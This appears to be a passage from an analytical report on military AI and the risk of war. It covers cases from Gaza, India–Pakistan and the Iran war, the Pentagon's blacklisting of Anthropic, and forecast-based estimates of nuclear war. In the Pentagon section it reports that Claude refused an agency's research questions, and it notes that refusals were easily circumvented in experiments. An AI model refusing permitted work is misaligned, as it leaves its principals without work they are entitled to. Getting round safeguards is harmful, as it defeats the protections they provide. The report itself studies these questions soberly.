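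Software that supplies targets this quickly keeps an army from running out of things to bomb, which removes one limit on bombing. But Abraham's sources also said that commanders loosened the rules, allowing 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. Without that change, officers would have had to reject many of the strikes, however many names the program produced. The war began with Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, and it spread to Lebanon, Yemen and Iran through alliances that existed long before Lavender.

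### India and Pakistan

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India attacked sites in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries exchanged missiles, drones and air strikes until 10 May.

An Indian general said later that year that the army had used AI to combine sensor data and identify targets, with 94 per cent accuracy. This is one side's claim about its own success, and much more is public about the false information. In a deepfake viewed about 700,000 times, Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two aircraft, and some Indian news outlets repeated the claim. Many other falsehoods did not require AI. People passed off video-game footage as combat, and Indian television channels wrongly reported that India's navy had attacked Karachi's port.

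Matt Korda, a co-author of SIPRI's chapter on nuclear forces, said after the May 2025 fighting that disinformation, combined with strikes on nuclear-related sites, had risked turning it into a nuclear crisis. The worry is reasonable because a fake could affect leaders who already expect an attack, but his statement is not evidence that a fake changed any decision during the fighting.

A fake could also help end the fighting, because a government whose voters believe it has shot down enemy aircraft may find it easier to stop. People took the known steps towards the ceasefire. American officials pressed both governments, and senior officers of the two armies agreed by telephone to stop firing. India denies that the United States mediated.

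### Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American allies in the Gulf, and blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz. The Straits Times' *The costs of the Iran war* (2026) reports a preliminary peace deal after just over 15 weeks, but fighting resumed in July. By mid-November the two governments were in a stalemate with an American naval blockade in place, according to Infobae's *Amnistía Internacional denunció que Irán aprovechó la guerra contra EEUU e Israel* (2026).

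Estimates of the deaths in Iran differ by a factor of two, but all are in HSL-3. The Iranian health ministry counted about 3,500, and Hengaw, a human rights group based in Norway, about 7,650. An Iranian official put the toll at nearly 7,200, including 623 children, in *623 children among nearly 7,200 killed in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* (2026), published by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. That figure also covers the 12-day war of June 2025.

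The war's financial cost is harder to place on the scale. The Pentagon had spent about $48.3 billion by November. If an assessor counts that spending as a loss, the war is HSL-4 under CARMA's printed boundary of $40 billion, but HSL-3 if the boundary should have been $400 billion. Damage to the world economy would add to the loss.

The fullest account of AI's role is a BBC report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. It relies mostly on unnamed former officials and contractors. They said American analysts used Maven, a Palantir platform, to organise satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. A person who had seen a demonstration said officials also frequently used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

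In the opening days of the war with Iran, the US military said it had attacked more than 1,000 targets. AI may have helped it prepare that many targets so quickly, but the BBC's sources did not describe a machine ordering a strike. Donald Trump ordered the attack, and his government's stated reasons included Iran's nuclear programme and regime change. The United States had also bombed Iran the year before.

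A strike on a primary school in Minab on the first day of the war shows how little outsiders can tell about what part software played in a mistake. It killed 156 people, 120 of them pupils. Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công* notes that a UN investigation took these figures from the local prosecutor. Independent investigators concluded that an American missile hit the school, and some members of Congress criticised the use of Maven. But an old map, a careless analyst or a wrong suggestion from a program could have put the school on a target list.

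The best evidence that AI could have widened the war is the mistaken report on the Chinese ship's cargo, but the account of that mistake also depends on anonymous sources. The war did spread to Lebanon, the Gulf states and Yemen, but this was because of Iran's alliances and its decision to strike American bases and partners.

Ordinary deterrence, with no role for AI, can also explain the restraint. According to Infobae, the US government calculated that more bombing would not change the outcome and might lead Iran to attack energy plants in the Gulf.

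### What the Pentagon wanted from Claude

A dispute over Claude shows more clearly what an army wants from a language model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was the first advanced AI company whose tools the US government used for classified work. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

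The Pentagon then demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his department six months to stop using Claude. In March he formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

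Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, describes the restrictions more broadly, saying in a television interview that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Yet the BBC's sources say that analysts used Claude to help identify targets throughout the dispute. Either the terms were looser in practice than Michael suggests, or the two sides disagreed about what the terms covered.

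The courts have split over the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, because the laws behind them define that risk differently. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

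The appeals court's reasons matter for the risk of escalation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The Pentagon feared that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate in battle, and the court found that fear reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

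The Pentagon therefore wants models that refuse less often. Refusals were already easy to get around in the experiments with language models, and if there were fewer of them, even more would depend on the officer who reads the answer. But a refusal can do harm too, for example if a model won't help an officer check whether an alarm is false.

OpenAI, one of the companies now supplying the Pentagon, describes limits similar to Anthropic's. Its contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon's disagreement with Anthropic may therefore have been partly about who interprets such limits, not only about the uses.

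In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported on the Pentagon's plan to replace Claude. On 5 October, an official told the BBC that the Pentagon had stopped using it. The BBC's sources said that Claude was still supporting operations against Iran a week earlier. Lauren Kahn, co-author of the experiment on automation bias, took the delay as a sign that such tools are hard to remove once they are part of a larger system.

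On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and no decision was known as of late November. For now, the designation upheld in Washington remains in force, and an injunction blocks the one struck down in California (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

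Demand for this kind of software does not depend on one supplier. On 27 November Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million for Maven, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. NATO's operations command already uses Maven.

### Why four cases can't settle the question

Three of the four conflicts became long wars, and one stopped within days. If half of all such conflicts became long wars regardless of AI, a group of four would include at least three long wars 31 per cent of the time. These four were chosen because AI was used in them, so they are not a random sample. Each outcome also has at least one plausible explanation that does not involve AI.

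| Outcome | How AI might explain it | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO have not fought each other directly | Better intelligence reduced misunderstandings | Both sides feared nuclear war |
| Israel attacked about four times as many targets a day as in 2014 | Software found targets faster | The attack of 7 October, looser rules and more bombs |
| India and Pakistan stopped after four days | False reports of success made stopping easier | Nuclear weapons, American pressure and a telephone call |
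| The Iran war spread across the region | Quick targeting made a large first strike easier | Iran's alliances and the killing of its leader |

The February 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan offers a rough comparison. The two countries exchanged air strikes after a bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police, and that crisis also eased within days. Cheap, convincing deepfakes were not yet common, so a crisis can be short without them. The 2025 fighting was heavier, but both countries also had more drones and longer-range weapons by then.

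Counting more wars would take too long to show whether AI makes war more likely. Suppose AI raised the chance that a crisis becomes a war from 30 to 45 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 160 crises with AI and 160 without. The two groups would also have to be otherwise similar, which is unlikely, because the armies with the most AI tend to differ from the others in money, weapons and allies.

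### Which records would help

A single war contains thousands of decisions, so records from inside it could reveal more than a comparison of whole wars.

- **Decision logs** would record what a program recommended, what evidence the officer saw, how long the check took and what the officer decided. They must include rejected recommendations, or a researcher would see only the cases in which the human check failed. For the Minab strike, a log could show whether software proposed the school, and whether anyone questioned it.
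- **Intelligence reviews** would trace reports back to their sources and mark the parts a machine wrote. Reviewers could then compare the error rates of reports with and without AI, and ask whether any wrong report changed an order.
- **Timelines of misinformation** would give the time at which a fake appeared, when officials first saw it, and when they made each military decision. A deepfake that reached India's leaders after they had approved a strike cannot have caused that strike.

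The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) calls for high-risk military uses of AI to have audit logs, independent review and tests of how people work with the software. The logs would be most useful if an army introduced a tool in some units before others, because researchers could then compare similar units during the same weeks of a war. This would rule out many of the other explanations in the table.

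The removal of Claude allows a weaker version of this test, because reviewers could compare the speed and accuracy of American target reports before and after October 2026. But other language models took over some of the work, and by then the campaign relied more on a blockade than on bombing, so either of these could also explain a change in the reports. The raw records are secret, but a reviewer with clearance could publish totals, such as how often officers rejected a machine's recommendation, without revealing any operation.

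## How likely is each kind of war, and how much might AI add?

Four recent wars are too few to yield a rate, and no nuclear exchange has ever happened, so most published odds of great-power and nuclear war come from asking people. Their answers are hard to compare because the questions cover different events and different periods. Converting each answer to a yearly rate helps. If P is the chance that something happens within T years, and the risk is the same every year, then:

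yearly rate = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 5 per cent chance over 21 years, for example, is 1 − 0.95^(1/21), or about 0.24 per cent a year, if the rate is constant. That assumption is a simplification, since someone who expects the danger of war over Taiwan to be greatest before 2030 doesn't think the risk is spread evenly up to 2045.

### Nuclear catastrophe by 2045

The most careful survey of nuclear risk is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute. The respondents were 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people who had beaten experts and intelligence analysts in forecasting tournaments. The main question was how likely it is that, by 2045, nuclear weapons will kill more than ten million people within a five-year period. Such a war would be HSL-5 or HSL-6 on CARMA's scale.

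The median expert put the chance at 5 per cent, or 0.24 per cent a year. The median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent, or 0.05 per cent a year, and the median among 401 members of the public was 10 per cent, or 0.5 per cent a year.

The experts disagreed with one another even more than with the superforecasters. The middle half of their answers ran from 1 to 18.5 per cent, a twentyfold range in yearly rates. Williams and colleagues also asked everyone to guess the median expert's answer, to get some early evidence of accuracy. The third of experts who guessed worst had a median forecast of 25 per cent for the catastrophe itself, compared with 2 per cent for the third who guessed best. This is a reason for some caution about the high forecasts, but it doesn't prove them wrong.

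The superforecasters' record doesn't settle the matter either, because most evidence of their skill comes from questions resolved within one to six months. The experts also included few people from eastern Europe or East Asia, although the answer depends heavily on Russia, China and the two Koreas.

Older surveys give some idea of how much a question's wording affects the answer. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 88 superforecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity (roughly 800 million people) by 2050 at about 1.8 per cent, or 0.06 per cent a year. Two years later, superforecasters gave a slightly lower yearly rate for a war that killed at least ten million. Every war that passes the higher threshold also passes the lower one, so a consistent group could not give both answers at the same time. Opinions may have changed between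 the surveys, and the groups were not identical, but the comparison suggests that differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point mean very little.

### Clashes and invasions

Williams and colleagues also asked about events by 2030, including fighting that kills more than 500 people in a calendar year. The table adds two forecasts from 2022, one from the tournament and one from *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a report on a project to forecast the risk of nuclear war in 2022.

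| Event | Experts | Superforecasters | Yearly rates | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan by 2030 | 25% | 19% | 4.9% and 3.6% | HSL-4 or HSL-5 by description |
| India and Pakistan, over 500 deaths, by 2030 | 20% | 6.5% | 3.8% and 1.2% | HSL-2 or higher by deaths |
| China and the United States, over 500 deaths, by 2030 | 10% | 6% | 1.8% and 1.1% | HSL-4 by description |
| Russia and a NATO member other than the United States, over 500 deaths, by 2030 | 10% | 5.5% | 1.8% and 1.0% | HSL-4 by description |
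| Russia and the United States, over 500 deaths, by 2030 | 5% | 1.8% | 0.9% and 0.3% | HSL-4 by description |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | 5% | 1% | 0.24% and 0.05% | HSL-5 or HSL-6 |
| Full-scale nuclear war begins in 2022 | 0.35%, from one group of forecasters | | 0.35% | HSL-6 by description |
| Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 3.4% | 1.8% | 0.12% and 0.06% | HSL-6 |

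The rates for events by 2030 assume 5.7 years from the time of the survey. The figures of 3.4 and 0.12 per cent in the last row come from only 12 experts.

None of these questions is specifically about a great-power war on the scale of the world wars. A naval battle with 600 dead and a war that killed millions would both count as fighting between China and the United States. The statistical record is the only basis for estimating the chance of a very large conventional war. Clauset estimates a 43 per cent chance per century of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, which works out at 0.56 per cent a year.

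The forecasts are also getting old. Since 2024 India and Pakistan have fought their short war, which killed far fewer than 500 people, and the United States has fought Iran. Public forecasting platforms such as Metaculus update their odds continually, and the same formula converts them. But the odds of any nuclear detonation can differ greatly from the odds of a nuclear war that kills millions, so anyone quoting a forecast has to include the wording of the question.

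The answers give a rough idea of how experts connect small wars with large ones. The median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would make a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 about 2.3 times as likely, raising the probability from 5 per cent to 11.5 per cent. The same group gave the invasion a 25 per cent chance, so futures in which it happens account for about 2.9 of the 5 percentage points. For the superforecasters, the share is a little over a third. These figures come from multiplying medians, and only 36 experts and 11 superforecasters gave usable answers on the effect of an invasion. Forecasters might also raise the odds partly because an invasion would reveal something about China's leaders, not only because the fighting could escalate.

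Even after an invasion, the median expert would expect no nuclear catastrophe. Fighting between Russia and the United States would roughly triple the risk, but it would still be well below 50%. In the 2022 project, the forecasters thought nuclear escalation was most likely to come from an accident or a response to a false alarm.

### Does a world war have a 40 per cent chance?

The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, surveys strategists each year about the coming decade. In *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), more than 40 per cent of 447 respondents expected another world war within ten years. The survey describes such a war as a multifront conflict among great powers, which is close to the definition of a global war used here. The share was 40 per cent in the previous year's survey, *Welcome to 2035* (2025).

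These figures are the shares of people who said yes, which newspapers can easily mistake for probabilities. Suppose everyone who said yes put the chance of war above one half and everyone who said no put it below. If 40 per cent said yes, the average probability could be anywhere between 20 per cent (if those saying yes were barely above one half and the others were certain of peace) and 70 per cent (if those saying yes were certain of war and the others were barely below one half). The yearly rate could then be anywhere between about 2 and 11 per cent.

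Both ends of the range are above the table's expert rates for fighting between China and the United States, even though a world war is rarer. The respondents may have become more pessimistic since 2024, or some people may say they "expect" a war when they mean it is a serious possibility.

Answers of this kind can also change quickly. The share expecting a state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon within ten years fell from 48 to 22 per cent between the last two surveys, while the share expecting a world war hardly changed. Aylward and colleagues suggest that respondents had become less worried about particular actors. The share expecting Russia to use one, for example, fell from 26 to 15 per cent. The real danger probably did not halve in a year. About half the respondents were American, roughly three-quarters were over 50, and all answered in November and December 2025, before the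 war with Iran began.

The survey is more useful for showing where strategists see the danger. Of those who expected a world war, 43 per cent thought it would begin over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea, 25 per cent in Eastern Europe and 13 per cent in the Middle East.

### What the Delphi study measured

The 2026 Delphi study, which Saeri and colleagues ran in three rounds in late 2025, seems to come closer to the question about AI. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the results online, each expert divided 100 points among the five severity levels by how likely each level of harm was between 2025 and 2030. The experts assumed "business as usual", a future in which governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each figure comes from fewer than 272 experts.

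On average, the experts gave "competitive dynamics" a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm (95 per cent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6), and weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0 per cent chance (15.1 to 27.5). The averages fell to 7 and 12 per cent if governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The same formula converts 16.6 and 21.0 per cent over five years to 3.6 and 4.6 per cent a year. The second rate is about 19 times the median expert's rate for a nuclear catastrophe, but neither is a probability of war.

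Much of what the two categories cover is not war. "Competitive dynamics" describes a race in which companies or states release unsafe AI systems, so it would include an AI released too early that wrecked the banking system. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes malware written by criminals and biological weapons made by terrorists.

The experts had to rate each event by the highest level that any type of harm reached, so an event can also meet the threshold without killing anyone. A loss of $100 billion would qualify, as would the collapse of democracy worldwide. The war with Iran, which is only HSL-3 by deaths, had cost the Pentagon nearly half that sum by November.

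Even the part of the estimate that concerns war has no baseline. It covers harm from weapons that AI improves, so it could include deaths in a war that the same governments would have fought anyway. The averages are also sensitive to a few very high answers, unlike the medians in Williams and colleagues. Adding the two percentages would count some events twice, since a race between states could lead to the weapons. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as a summary of the panel's beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies.

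### The nearest thing to an estimate of AI's share

None of these surveys separates the risk of war that AI adds from the risk that would exist without it, though one question in Williams and colleagues comes fairly close. They asked how the chance of a nuclear catastrophe would change if the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France agreed on a way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and suspended the use of high-risk models there. They asked only about the effects of the agreement itself, not what it would reveal about relations between the five countries.

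The median expert thought the agreement would cut the risk by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster by 7 per cent. These estimates imply that the risk without the agreement is 1.25 times (1/0.8) the risk with it for experts, and about 1.08 times for superforecasters. About a fifth of the experts expected no effect, and nobody in either group thought the agreement would increase the risk.

These multipliers cover only part of what AI might do. The agreement would leave out India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, and would not restrict autonomous boats, deepfakes or the race to build AGI. It might also fail to remove all the risk from AI in nuclear command, in which case the multiplier understates that risk. But agreeing on a shared method might help the five rivals understand one another better in general, and some of the 20 per cent could come from that rather than from reducing the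 risk from AI.

The median participant would not change their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect. This is hard to reconcile with the fear that AI will expose hidden weapons. The reason is unclear from the study, but many participants may have thought that enough other weapons would survive.

### Building an estimate

Since Kempkey and colleagues give no size for AI's effect, an assessor who wanted a number would need a rate of war without AI, the increase from each mechanism, a correction for overlap and an allowance for the wars that AI helps to prevent:

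rate with AI = b × (1 + (1 − o) × (a₁ + a₂ + …) − c)

Here b is the baseline, each a is the increase from one mechanism as a share of the baseline, o is the part of those increases that the assessor has counted twice, and c is the share of the baseline that AI prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without AI the chance of a nuclear catastrophe would be 0.20 per cent a year:

- Wrong warnings and bad advice add 15 per cent, preventive attacks 10 per cent, more vulnerable launchers 10 per cent and clashes that nobody ordered 5 per cent. The sum is 40 per cent.
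- A fifth of that is double counting, which leaves 32 per cent.
- Better warning and communication prevent 12 per cent, so the net increase is 20 per cent and the rate is 0.24 per cent.

If all four mechanisms were twice as strong and AI had no calming effect, the rate would be 0.33 per cent. If they were half as strong and the calming effect were twice as large, it would be 0.18 per cent, lower than without AI. The surveys don't rule out either case, so even whether AI raises or lowers the rate overall is a matter of judgement.

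The experts who gave the 0.24 per cent figure answered in 2024 and presumably already allowed for the AI they expected to see by 2045. Multiplying their figure by a factor for AI would count its effect twice. It would be better to ask the same experts for two forecasts, one for a world in which military AI stays as it is and one for the world they expect.

Overlap between mechanisms is also hard to account for. A clash between autonomous boats that led to a false alarm and then to a nuclear launch could count under two mechanisms, and Kempkey and colleagues warn that the spread of AI drives several of their pathways at once. But mechanisms can also strengthen one another. If AI doubled both the number of crises and the chance that a crisis became a war, there would be four times as many wars, while adding the two increases would give only three times as many. In that case, o would be negative.

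The policy forecasts show that simply multiplying separate estimates can be unreliable. Williams and colleagues tested six general policies, including the AI agreement, a secure crisis communications network for leaders (a 25 per cent reduction in risk, according to the median expert) and fail-safe reviews of nuclear systems (20 per cent). Multiplying the experts' six medians would leave 35 per cent of the original risk, but when asked about all six policies together, the median expert thought 50 per cent would remain, which suggests that the policies' effects overlap. For superforecasters, the product is 64 per cent and the direct answer 58 per cent, so they seem to have thought the policies would work slightly better together.

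### Expected deaths across the levels

The table gives expected deaths per year for each level. All its numbers are illustrative. The chance for HSL-5 is near Clauset's rate, the chance for HSL-6 is near the superforecasters' answer in the 2022 tournament, and two billion deaths is within the range of the famine models. A war that escalates counts only at the highest level it reaches.

| Level | Yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
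|---|---|---|---|
| HSL-2, border clash | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| HSL-3, limited regional war | 20% | 7,000 | 1,400 |
| HSL-4, major regional war or limited great-power war | 10% | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| HSL-5, very large war | 0.5% | 30 million | 150,000 |
| HSL-6, nuclear war with famine | 0.05% | 2 billion | 1,000,000 |

HSL-6 accounts for about 85 per cent of the total of 1.18 million, although the chance of such a war is only 1 in 2,000 a year. The total is an average over many possible years. In nearly all of them far fewer people would die, but in a rare year with an HSL-6 war, civilisation might not recover.

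That result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure:

| Yearly chance of HSL-6 | Expected deaths from all levels | Share from HSL-6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.2 million | 98% |
| 0.05% | 1.18 million | 85% |
| 0.005% | 281,000 | 36% |
| 0.0005% | 191,000 | 5% |

With these assumptions, HSL-6 outweighs all the other levels together if its chance is above about 1 in 11,000 a year. If such a war killed 500 million people, the minimum for the level, the threshold would be about 1 in 2,800. The superforecasters' rate of 0.06 per cent, or roughly 1 in 1,700, is above both thresholds, but not far above the second. Someone who thinks the famine models overstate the soot could reasonably put the chance of HSL-6 below 1 in 2,800. Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to decide which policies are worth the money, partly because the largest wars, which they did not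 ask about separately, probably matter most.

On the same figures, making an HSL-6 war more likely would add far more expected deaths than the same percentage increase in the chance of HSL-4 wars would add directly. If AI made an HSL-6 war 20 per cent more likely, it would add 200,000 expected deaths a year. To add as many through the direct harm of HSL-4 wars, AI would have to raise their yearly chance from 10 to about 77 per cent.

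Smaller wars still matter because some of them may escalate. Suppose that for every 400 wars that stay at HSL-4, one more starts the same way but reaches HSL-6. These escalating wars would then account for half of the 0.05 per cent. If AI doubled the number of wars that start this way, it would add 30,000 expected deaths a year from wars that stayed at HSL-4 and 500,000 from wars that reached HSL-6.
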